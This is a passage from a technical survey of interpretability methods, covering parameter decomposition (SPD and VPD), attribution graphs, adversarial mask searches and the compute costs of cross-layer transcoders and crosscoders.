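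Across 20 four-step chains, the strongest link's average share fell from 0.28 to 0.24 for S2S and from 0.17 to 0.15 for end-to-end SAEs. The S2S chains are clearer, but each one leaves out most of the links. In the praise example, the product of the three shares is only about 0.02.

To check whether linked features had similar meanings, Kaneko and colleagues used one language model to describe 50 features at layer 17 and their strongest successors. A second model, blind to the method, classified 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random S2S pairs as expressing the same concept. Kaneko and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and have not run blinded studies with human judges.

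Linked features would also have similar meanings if a feature simply persisted across layers. S2S predicts the entire next activation, which contains both what the layer passed on and what it newly computed, so its links do not separate the two. The praise feature may have stayed in the residual stream from layer 14 to layer 17 without any layer changing it much. The splits and merges are more likely to reflect real computation, but Kaneko and colleagues have not traced the full causes of any chain. For instance, they did not remove the speech feature and check whether both of its successors switched off.

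## Parameter decomposition: sparse parts of the weights

Transcoders, crosscoders, CLTs and S2S all learn new features and use them to imitate the network. The imitation can compute its output differently from the original, as when a CLT combines the computation of two layers into one feature. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

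The parts run inside the original architecture, with its neurons and attention heads, which rules out some shortcuts. For example, a CLT merged the two steps of the hand-built network, but a parameter decomposition of that network must include the second-layer neuron's weights to give the right output.

The method has three versions, all from the same line of research: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025, and adversarial parameter decomposition in April 2026. The last is called VPD because APD was already taken.

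### Splitting a weight matrix

In SPD and VPD, the basic part is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix $u v^\top$ that reads one direction and writes another. Given an activation $x$, it computes the dot product $v \cdot x$ and outputs that multiple of $u$. A transcoder feature does much the same but also applies its own threshold. A subcomponent has no threshold, so the only nonlinear steps are those of the original model. The full weight matrix is

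$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is a remainder that the subcomponents don't capture.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition. Suppose a network recovers the three triangle features from their two dimensions by multiplying by a matrix whose rows are the feature directions and then applying a ReLU. This matrix has rank two but is exactly the sum of three subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes to one output. The table shows what happens when only feature 1 is active, so that the activation is (1, 0).

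| Subcomponent | Contribution to its output | Output after the ReLU | Output without the subcomponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

On this input, the network needs only subcomponent 1, because the ReLU sets the negative contributions of subcomponents 2 and 3 to zero. Removing either of them, wholly or in part, changes nothing.

### From attributions to random masks

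In APD, each part was a full set of weights for the network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much every part contributed to the output. It then summed the $k$ most important parts and ran the network again with only those weights. Training pushed the second run's output to match the original, the parts to sum to the original weights, and the parts to have low rank.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this design. Each part takes as much memory as the entire network. The user has to choose $k$ in advance, and APD found the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

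SPD solves the memory problem by using rank-one subcomponents. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but each subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Researchers can group subcomponents into larger parts afterwards.

To replace both $k$ and the gradients, SPD trains a causal importance function. For each subcomponent and input, this function outputs a number $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

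$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $g = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, for example, the mask is 0.8.

The training loss penalises any difference between the masked model's output and the original's. If a subcomponent's importance is too low, random masks damage the output and training raises that importance. Another penalty pushes all importances towards zero, so only the subcomponents needed to reproduce the output should keep high values. The number of active subcomponents can then vary between inputs.

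SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that its predecessor, APD, could handle, and in two harder ones on which APD struggled. Bushnaq and colleagues did not apply SPD to a language model, and they grouped the subcomponents by hand because they already knew the mechanisms.

### Why every combination of removals matters

Random masks were too weak a test for language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when decompositions were trained only with random masks, a deliberate search could find masks that removed only supposedly unimportant parts and still made the predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds such a search to the training.

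Removing all the unimportant parts at once isn't enough, as a small example shows. Suppose subcomponent A adds 2 to the score of a closing bracket, B adds 3, and C subtracts 3.

| Parts left in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| A only | 2 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | −1 |

Removing B and C together leaves the score at 2, so if we tested only that combination, we would count only A as important. But removing C alone raises the score to 5, and removing B alone lowers it to −1. Under VPD's stricter rule, B and C are both important on this input because the output depends on each of them.

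The rule also pushes training toward a better split. If B and C read the same direction, a single subcomponent can replace both. That subcomponent contributes zero to this score, so removing it has no effect, and only A remains important.

The stricter rule matters when researchers combine explanations. Suppose A explains one prompt and B explains another. A model containing both should reproduce the right output on both prompts, but here it would give a score of 5 on the first. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme decomposition with a separate part for every training example, which marks only that example's part as important for it. This decomposition would reproduce every output without explaining how the network works. Requiring all combinations to work excludes it, because the parts made for other examples would interfere. The same requirement is meant to prevent feature splitting.

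Random masks can miss failures of this kind. If B and C both have an importance of 0, the error in the score is 3 times the difference between their two masks. With random masks, the typical error is about 1.2, while the worst case is 3. The gap grows with the number of parts. If 100 parts each add 0.1 to the score and another 100 each subtract 0.1, the typical error with random masks is about 0.4, because the contributions mostly cancel. Keeping every positive part and removing every negative one gives an error of 10.

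VPD looks for these bad combinations by gradient ascent. It starts with a value of $r$ for each subcomponent, calculates how changing each value would affect the error, and adjusts the values to increase the error. To save computation during training, it keeps the values from one batch of text to the next and takes only three steps on each batch.

### The five losses

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

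| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under masks found by the search |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random masks |
| Importance minimality | High importances, summed over subcomponents and tokens |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ |

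Both reconstruction losses use KL divergence. The random masks apply to a randomly chosen set of weight matrices, which may contain one matrix or all of them, so VPD trains with both small and large portions of the model replaced.

The importance minimality loss sums $g^p$. Training starts with $p = 2$, which makes the optimisation easier, and steadily lowers $p$ to 0.4, which makes the sum closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

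The frequency loss addresses a fault that the importance loss can't correct. A single rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where one mechanism seemed to operate when the subcomponent's reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. If each mechanism matters on four different tokens, the total number of times a subcomponent is important is eight whether the mechanisms share one subcomponent or have one each, so the importance loss is the same.

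To favour the split, the frequency loss charges each subcomponent

$$s \log_2(1+s),$$

where $s$ is the sum of its values of $g^p$ over the batch. The combined subcomponent costs 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4, while the two separate ones cost 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula partly by trial and error and say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

The last loss penalizes the size of the remainder. Unlike a subcomponent, the remainder can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation that the subcomponents miss. VPD always gives it an importance of 0, so the masks can remove it at any time. The model's outputs therefore shouldn't depend on it, and the size penalty is an extra safeguard.

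VPD also changed the causal importance function. In SPD, a tiny network estimated each subcomponent's importance from that subcomponent's own reading $v \cdot x$. VPD uses one eight-layer transformer, which receives the inputs to every weight matrix at every position in the text, including later positions. It can therefore assign low importance to a subcomponent that has a large reading but no effect because a later layer doesn't use its output. But its estimates depend on information that isn't available to the model at that point, so they describe the finished computation rather than a step in it.

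### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the attention layers and MLPs, but not the embeddings.

| Layer | Subcomponents available | In use | Active per token |
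|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as in use if its average importance is above one millionth, and as active on a token if its importance on that token is above zero. On average, about 2% of the subcomponents in use are active on a given token.

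The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text without the remainder. The last column gives the percentage of training after which the original model had the same cross-entropy.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
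| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The figure of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the same model, but it doesn't test sparsity. Random masks don't test it either, because they leave an unimportant subcomponent at half strength on average. The row for importances above 0, where cross-entropy rises by 0.23, is the fairest test of the claim that 205 subcomponents are enough.

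When a 16-million-feature SAE replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute, so a similar figure for a whole model looks good. The comparison is loose, however, because it depends on how efficiently each model was trained, and the two models differ enormously in size.

### Failure under a longer search

To measure the worst case, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a new search for harmful masks on held-out text. They varied the number of search steps and measured the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's.

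| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For scale, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model's KL divergence is far higher, even though the search can only weaken subcomponents that VPD has marked as less than fully important.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible mask. In theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons, and each inactive circuit adds a little noise. The noise normally cancels, as in the example with 200 small parts, but a search over masks can prevent this by keeping only the noise with one sign. To withstand every mask, a decomposition would have to mark every inactive circuit as important, which would defeat its purpose.

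To limit this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same value of $r$ for a subcomponent on all 128 passages in the test batch, so the masks had to cause damage across many texts and couldn't be adapted to the noise in a single one. The search still found such masks, which makes noise a less convincing explanation for the whole failure. They acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect that better search methods could improve it.

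They also don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals a researcher might actually make, and on which texts. For example, a rare combination that breaks the model may not matter to someone who wants to remove its knowledge of biology, but it matters more to someone who hopes to combine thousands of small explanations into an account of the whole network.

### Linking the subcomponents into graphs

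To trace a prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs with subcomponents as the nodes. Let $a_s = v_s \cdot x$ be the reading of an earlier subcomponent, $g_s$ its importance, and $a_t$ the reading of a later subcomponent. The edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = \left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} a_s\, g_s.$$

The star means the calculation blocks gradients through all other subcomponents, so the edge measures only the direct effect. For example, if the derivative is 0.3, the earlier reading is 2 and its importance is 1, the edge is 0.6, but if its importance is 0, the edge is also 0.

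These edges are less exact than the links between transcoder features. They pass through the model's MLP neurons and attention weights, so they change with the input. A gradient can also underestimate an effect, for example when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. The graph shows how strongly one part influences another, but not the function that connects them.

Even a simple prompt usually activates hundreds of subcomponents. To find the ones a particular prediction depends on, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and train new importances for that prompt. The new importances have to preserve only the chosen prediction, under both random and adversarial masks.

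#### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents, and its strongest edges form two paths. The first starts at "princess", where a first-layer MLP subcomponent responds to female names and text about women, among other things. Attention in the fourth layer carries this information to "lost" and promotes "her". Removing the last subcomponent on this path from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his". On the second path, third-layer MLP subcomponents detect that "lost" is a verb and promote pronouns.

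Bushnaq and colleagues then repeated the pruning without random or adversarial masks. This left only six subcomponents, which were almost exactly the strongest ones on the same two paths. The table gives the probability of "her" when they ran the model with each graph.

| Masks on the other subcomponents | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
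| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph gives the right answer with more confidence than the original model and also works for "The lady lost her crown", but it fails under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents are sufficient to produce "her" but leave out the computation that suppresses other predictions. They think many published circuits have the same problem, because researchers usually test only whether a circuit works when everything outside it is absent.

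The larger graph is safer but much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to interpret all 150 subcomponents. It is also incomplete, since adversarial masks still lowered the probability to 0.443.

On a second prompt, "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 subcomponents appeared again at the same positions, including those on the verb path, but the subcomponents that carry information about women did not. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six main subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

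### Changing the weights by hand

A subcomponent is part of the model's weights, so researchers can edit it directly. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit couldn't change what follows every colon, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active on the first character of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. In one of them, they kept the direction it reads but replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of "o". The model then predicted "o" after the start of an emoticon, with some side effects on other text.

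For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same weight matrix, to make the same change. Adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby tokens than the manual edit, but more on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both. The training examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was important, so the adapters also benefited from the decomposition.

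Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour whose subcomponents are used for almost nothing else. The edit shows that a subcomponent's role can be clear enough to predict the effect of changing it, but not that manual editing is generally better than fine-tuning.

### Do mechanisms add up?

The most basic objection is to the assumption, often called weight linearity, that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. In an online discussion of APD and SPD, one researcher pointed out that the methods' successes came from toy models in which each weight clearly belonged to one mechanism. Real networks probably use the same neurons for several mechanisms, and a neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs.

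For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU($p + q - 1$), where $p$ comes from mechanism A and $q$ from mechanism B. On some token, A contributes 1.5 and B contributes −0.3 as interference, so the neuron outputs 0.2. Removing B's weights raises the output to 0.5, although B has no useful role on this token. The split works only if such interference is small or does not affect later layers.

The critic distinguished this assumption from a weaker one, that a network's weights can be changed to remove A, B or both. That might be possible even if the weights for A and the weights for B don't add up to the weights for the two together. Such a network would have separate mechanisms, but a method that requires the weights to add up could not find them.

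There are also reasons to expect mechanisms to add together. Theoretical constructions for computing in superposition work this way, although the critic knew of no trained network that followed them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that unrelated circuits would corrupt each other's results if they interacted strongly, so training should keep their interactions weak. In a rough measurement of the first layer's MLP, many of the strongest interactions were between subcomponents of the same group or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly all the others.

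The language-model results support an approximate version of the assumption. A small share of the subcomponents reproduced most of the model's predictive ability, which would be unlikely if its mechanisms were completely entangled. But given the failure under long searches, nobody has yet shown that the unused subcomponents can be removed freely.

#### Maps with more features than dimensions

The requirement that the parts sum to the original weights can also rule out a split that looks natural. Suppose a matrix multiplies every two-dimensional activation by 5, and the activations contain the three triangle features. Giving each feature its own part, which reads the feature's direction and writes it back five times as strongly, would break the requirement. Because the directions overlap, the three parts would add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5 instead of 5.

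Shrinking the parts by a third makes the sum correct, but no part can then produce the correct output for its feature alone. When only feature 1 is active with strength 1, the output should be (5, 0). Feature 1's part now supplies (3.33, 0) and the other two parts supply the remaining (1.67, 0), so all three are important. Nothing here removes the overlap, as the ReLU did in the earlier triangle example.

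A transcoder doesn't have this restriction, because its features don't have to sum to anything in the original weights. It could give each feature its own unit and threshold.

The reply is that this matrix has only one mechanism, multiplying everything by 5. Describing the matrix as a separate part for each of many features would take more information than its four numbers contain. Also, no change to the matrix would remove one of those features and leave the others alone. The critic agreed that a single part was the right description.

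SPD produced a similar result in one of its harder tests, which inserted a matrix that leaves two-dimensional activations unchanged. It found two subcomponents that were active on every input and together formed one rank-two mechanism. VPD can automatically group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, but it doesn't yet detect groups whose members act at different positions in the text.

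This reply makes sense if the aim is to list the operations in the weights. It is less helpful for finding out which features passed through the matrix on a particular token, because a parameter decomposition would give the same operation every time, while a sparse dictionary could distinguish the features.

#### Mechanisms that are always active

A reader of the VPD work raised a related concern about sparsity over tokens. A mechanism that matters for safety, such as one behind a character's sustained deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. VPD can represent mechanisms that are active on most tokens. In the second layer, for example, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. But if a complicated mechanism needs all its parts on nearly every token, the two minimality losses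 give little guidance on how to divide it.

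## What it costs to decompose every layer

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models but includes CLTs for only the two smallest. According to the paper, dictionaries that span several layers need far more computing resources to train than single-layer ones. Most of the difference comes from the number of decoders.

### Counting parameters

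Take a model with $L$ layers, activations of width $d$ and a dictionary of $n$ features per layer. A matrix that connects the features of one layer to the activation at one layer has $nd$ entries. Separate SAEs or transcoders need one encoder and one decoder per layer, so ignoring biases they have

$$2Lnd$$

parameters. S2S has the same number. A CLT also has $L$ encoders, but its first-layer features write to $L$ layers, its second-layer features to $L-1$, and so on down to 1. That makes $L(L+1)/2$ decoders and a total of

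$$nd\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right).$$

Dividing the second total by the first gives $(L+3)/4$. A CLT for a 12-layer model is therefore 3.75 times as large as a set of transcoders with the same features per layer, and a CLT for a 61-layer model would be 16 times as large.

An acausal crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each feature at every layer. With $n$ features, it therefore has $2Lnd$ parameters, the same as $L$ SAEs with $n$ features each. Increasing its features to $Ln$, to match the SAEs' total, multiplies its parameter count by $L$, to $2L^2nd$. A weakly causal crosscoder reads each feature from only one layer, so it has the same parameter count as a CLT.

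The table shows the results of these formulas for GPT-2 Small (12 layers, width 768) with 24,576 features per layer and for Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers, width 2,048) with 65,536.

| Design | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs or transcoders | 0.45 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Acausal crosscoder, $n$ features in total | 0.45 billion | 4.3 billion |
| CLT or weakly causal crosscoder | 1.7 billion | 20.4 billion |
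| Acausal crosscoder, $Ln$ features in total | 5.4 billion | 68.7 billion |

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, so its CLT is about 14 times as large as the model itself. The paper on *CLT-Forge*, the open-source training library, gives 27.4 billion parameters for a Llama 3.2 1B CLT. That figure is based on 98,304 features per layer, more than the developers used in their main run, and the formula used to calculate it omits one decoder per layer.

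### Five separate costs

#### Running the model

Every method needs the model's activations on a large sample of text. One forward pass produces the activations of all layers, so collecting them all takes no more arithmetic than collecting only the last layer's, but it requires moving $L$ times as much data.

A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. For Llama 3.2 1B that is about 2.5 billion operations per token.

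#### The dictionary's arithmetic

Training a dictionary takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training a Llama CLT with 20.4 billion parameters therefore takes about 122 billion operations per token, roughly 50 times as many as running the model.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B for a billion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, assuming that it reaches half its maximum speed. The rule above gives a similar operation count. The model has 26 layers of width 2,304, so the CLT has about 67 billion parameters, and six times that number times a billion tokens is 4.0 × 10²⁰.

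#### Storing activations

Researchers can compute activations as training needs them or save them to disk first. Saving makes it easier to shuffle the tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Saving also lets several training runs use the same activations.

A CLT needs the input and output of every MLP, which for Llama 3.2 1B is 2 × 16 × 2,048 = 65,536 numbers per token. Storing these for 300 million tokens at two bytes per number takes about 39 terabytes. *CLT-Forge* gives about 20 terabytes for this case, which would be consistent with storing one vector per layer instead of two.

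#### Memory for the decoders

The Llama CLT has 20.4 billion parameters, which take up 41 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training also requires memory for each parameter's gradient and for the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps per parameter. Even at two bytes per number, the total is 163 gigabytes, while the common type of H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

#### Backpropagation through the model

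Each training step of an end-to-end SAE has to run the layers after the SAE and send gradients back through them. Saved activations can't replace this computation, because the later activations change whenever the SAE does. If every layer has its own SAE, the layers after it have to run again for each SAE.

### Two CLTs on eight GPUs

The developers of *CLT-Forge* report two complete runs, each on a single machine with eight H100s.

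| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Training time | 5 h 04 min | 17 h 35 min |
| GPU-hours | 41 | 141 |
| Final L0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Explained variance | 0.75 | 0.746 |

The paper doesn't specify whether L0 counts active features in one layer or in all layers. In the GPT-2 run, explained variance peaked early and then fell as the sparsity penalty increased, so more training at the final penalty might not have improved it.

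Arithmetic accounts for only part of these times. By the rule of six operations, the Llama run needed about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take 21 hours on one H100 at the speed Ameisen and colleagues assume, but it took 141 GPU-hours. Loading activations, moving data between GPUs and slow memory access could all have contributed, though the paper gives no breakdown.

#### Splitting the features

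The standard way to use several GPUs is to put a full copy of the dictionary on each and give each copy different tokens. A Llama CLT is too large for this. *CLT-Forge* instead divides the features among the GPUs, as Ameisen and colleagues did. With eight GPUs, each GPU holds 8,192 features per layer and all their encoder and decoder weights, or about 2.6 billion parameters.

All the GPUs receive the same tokens, and each computes its own features' contribution to the predicted output of every MLP. The GPUs then exchange and sum these contributions. Each GPU uses the total to compute the error and update its own weights.

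The addition step is harder for CLTs than for transcoders because the GPUs must exchange predictions for every layer instead of just one. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT needs the same amount of arithmetic per GPU as a per-layer transcoder but $L$ times the network bandwidth. They advise anyone training CLTs to spend more time optimising communication between GPUs.

#### Compressing the activations

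*CLT-Forge* converts the stored activations from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, with one scale factor per layer, and then applies ordinary lossless compression. The paper reports that this makes the files up to 3.6 times smaller, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. It also reports that the Llama files shrank from about 20 terabytes to about 4, although a 3.6-fold reduction would leave about 5.6 terabytes.

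The 12.5% error is sizable compared with the roughly 25% of the variance that the CLT itself leaves unexplained. The paper doesn't compare a CLT trained on compressed activations with one trained on the originals, so we can't tell whether compression makes the features worse.

Reading saved activations from disk is faster than recomputing them, but writing them the first time is slow. Caching therefore saves time only if researchers reuse the activations enough, for example by training several CLTs to find a good sparsity penalty. Several machines can write different parts of the files at once, which reduces the number of uses needed before caching saves time.

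### Four methods on one GPU

Kaneko and colleagues timed the training of four methods on three models, using the same code and one A100, an older Nvidia GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the times in hours.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 2.1 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| S2S | 3.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| CLT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 34.4 |
| End-to-end SAE | 8.4 | 24.8 | 50.0 |

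Backpropagation through the model can add a lot of training time. End-to-end SAEs have as many parameters as ordinary SAEs but took four to six times as long to train. S2S avoids nearly all of that added time because only its last layer learns from the model's predictions. Most of its extra time compared with SAEs comes from its second pass over the text.

These hours are not comparable with the *CLT-Forge* times. In the second phase of S2S, the billion training tokens are split across the layers, so each pair of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Large gets only 27.8 million. In the *CLT-Forge* runs, every token trained every layer. The preprint doesn't specify whether the SAE baselines split their tokens as S2S did. The models, GPUs and dictionary sizes also differ.

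Kaneko and colleagues report surprisingly low times for CLTs. Their CLT for Gemma 2 2B, with 16 features per dimension, has about 958,000 features in total and took 34.4 hours on a GPU slower than an H100. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features would take 210 hours on an H100, for the same model and number of tokens. At that rate, the smaller CLT should take about 100 hours on an H100.

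It is also unclear how the training of this CLT fit in the A100's memory. Its parameters, about 32 billion at two bytes each, fill 64 of the 80 gigabytes and leave too little room for gradients and optimiser averages. The run may have used sparse arithmetic, kept some of the numbers outside the GPU or used fewer tokens per layer, but the preprint doesn't explain this. The comparison between SAEs and S2S does not depend on these questions.

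In a separate test, Kaneko and colleagues trained S2S on Mistral-7B in 28.6 hours on eight A100s, or 229 GPU-hours. They ran the test once and trained no other method on that model for comparison.

### The Gemma suites and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, the largest public release. The storage is 5,500 times the 20 terabytes that *CLT-Forge* reports for its Llama run, but the Gemma Scope 2 figure covers every dictionary in the suite.

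For the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders on four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each crosscoder needs only four encoders and ten decoders, however deep the model is, but it can't show in which of the skipped layers a feature appeared or changed.

Ameisen and colleagues also estimated that training a CLT for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 H100-hours. This is 18 times the estimate for Gemma 2 2B, although the model has only about four times as many parameters. The increase in features and tokens accounts for a factor of 7.5, and the model's additional layers and greater width account for the rest.

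Anthropic trained its largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, on about 16 billion tokens. It has not published the compute used or Haiku's depth and width. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, training would take about 120,000 H100-hours, since this transcoder has six times as many features as the Gemma one and was trained on 5.3 times as many tokens. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

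Anthropic's largest models would need even more compute, because they have more layers and wider activations, and the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training tokens almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the number of features nearly quadruples the training compute.

#### CLTs and transcoders at equal cost

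A CLT takes more compute per feature but may need fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues found that with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. They conclude that CLTs are at least as efficient for understanding circuits. They add that another group might find transcoders less compute-intensive or easier to implement, and that transcoders or even plain neurons can still give useful graphs.

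The comparison covers only Anthropic's training code, which used dense arithmetic for both methods. Better code for sparse features would help CLTs more than transcoders, since most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders, and so would faster communication between GPUs. But a group with only a few GPUs can train transcoders one layer at a time, while a whole CLT has to fit into memory at once.

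### VPD

The 38,912 VPD subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues trained contain about 121 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the weight matrices they decompose. That is small compared with a CLT, but the network that estimates their causal importances is much larger.

That network takes 27,648 numbers per token as input, outputs one value per subcomponent, and has eight layers of width 2,048. If its MLPs have the proportions Bushnaq and colleagues usually choose, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

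VPD also needs many tokens. The main run used 13.1 billion, over 400,000 steps of 64 passages each, with 512 tokens per passage. The transcoders and CLTs that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for comparison used 500 million tokens. The original model was trained on 52.4 billion.

Each step runs the masked model four times, once with random masks and three times for the adversarial search. Over the whole run, the masked model processed 4 × 13.1 = 52.4 billion tokens, as many as the original model did in training. The importance network is eight times the model's size and was trained on a quarter as many tokens, so training it added about twice the arithmetic of training the model. By this rough count, decomposing the model with VPD took more computation than training it again from scratch would.

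A ratio above one matters little for a model with 67 million parameters, but it would be prohibitive for a large one. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need a larger importance network and that deeper ones may need more search steps. They also have to tune several settings for each new model, including the penalty on importances and two learning rates, and each trial requires another run. They list engineering improvements, better search methods and better importance functions as ways to scale further.

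### Costs after training

After a dictionary is trained, its features still have to be described. Labeling all of the Llama CLT's more than a million features requires finding text that strongly activates each one and paying for a language model to describe it. *CLT-Forge* divides the features among several GPUs and finds the texts in one pass over about 10 million tokens. To write descriptions, Bushnaq and colleagues used one of Google's large Gemini models, which labeled 10,000 subcomponents from up to 30 examples each. The Llama CLT would need a hundred times as many labels.

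Each attribution graph also takes computation, because the algorithm runs a backward pass through the underlying model to find the inputs to each feature. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features in the prompt. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and trace back only the most influential features until they reach a set number of nodes. This avoids computing a full graph and then deleting most of it.

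### Ways to reduce the cost

Sparse decoding is the most useful method researchers have put into practice for reducing computation. An ordinary decoder multiplies every feature's vector by its strength, even though nearly all the strengths are zero. A sparse decoder looks up only the active features' vectors, multiplies them by their strengths, and adds the results.

Sparse decoding is faster only when few features are active, because GPUs handle large regular multiplications much more efficiently than scattered lookups. In tests of *CLT-Forge*, sparse decoding was faster below about 20 active features (L0) for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the activations, below 50 for one 16 times as wide, and below 100 for one 32 times as wide. The library starts with ordinary decoding and switches to sparse decoding when L0 falls far enough. In the Llama run, L0 had dropped below 100 by a third of the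 way through training.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that sparse arithmetic could cut a CLT's operations by a factor of up to $L/2$, which would be eight for Llama 3.2 1B. The encoders limit the saving because they must compute every feature's reading to determine which features are active. Ameisen and colleagues did not implement sparse arithmetic. One complication was that JumpReLU training also sends gradients to some inactive features, which a sparse method would skip. McDougall and colleagues later used sparse arithmetic with JumpReLU and report that the number of operations then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so they split the decoders across many devices.

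They also started their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer SAEs they had already trained. Joining the SAEs directly produced many copies of the same feature. To avoid this, they went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a feature, they excluded the later-layer features whose read directions were closest to its write direction. They began training with many features active and lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps.

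Karvonen's method is the best-tested way to reduce the compute needed for end-to-end training. It uses the end-to-end loss only in a short final phase of training. McDougall and colleagues used a similar phase on a few selected dictionaries of theirs.

#### Untested ideas

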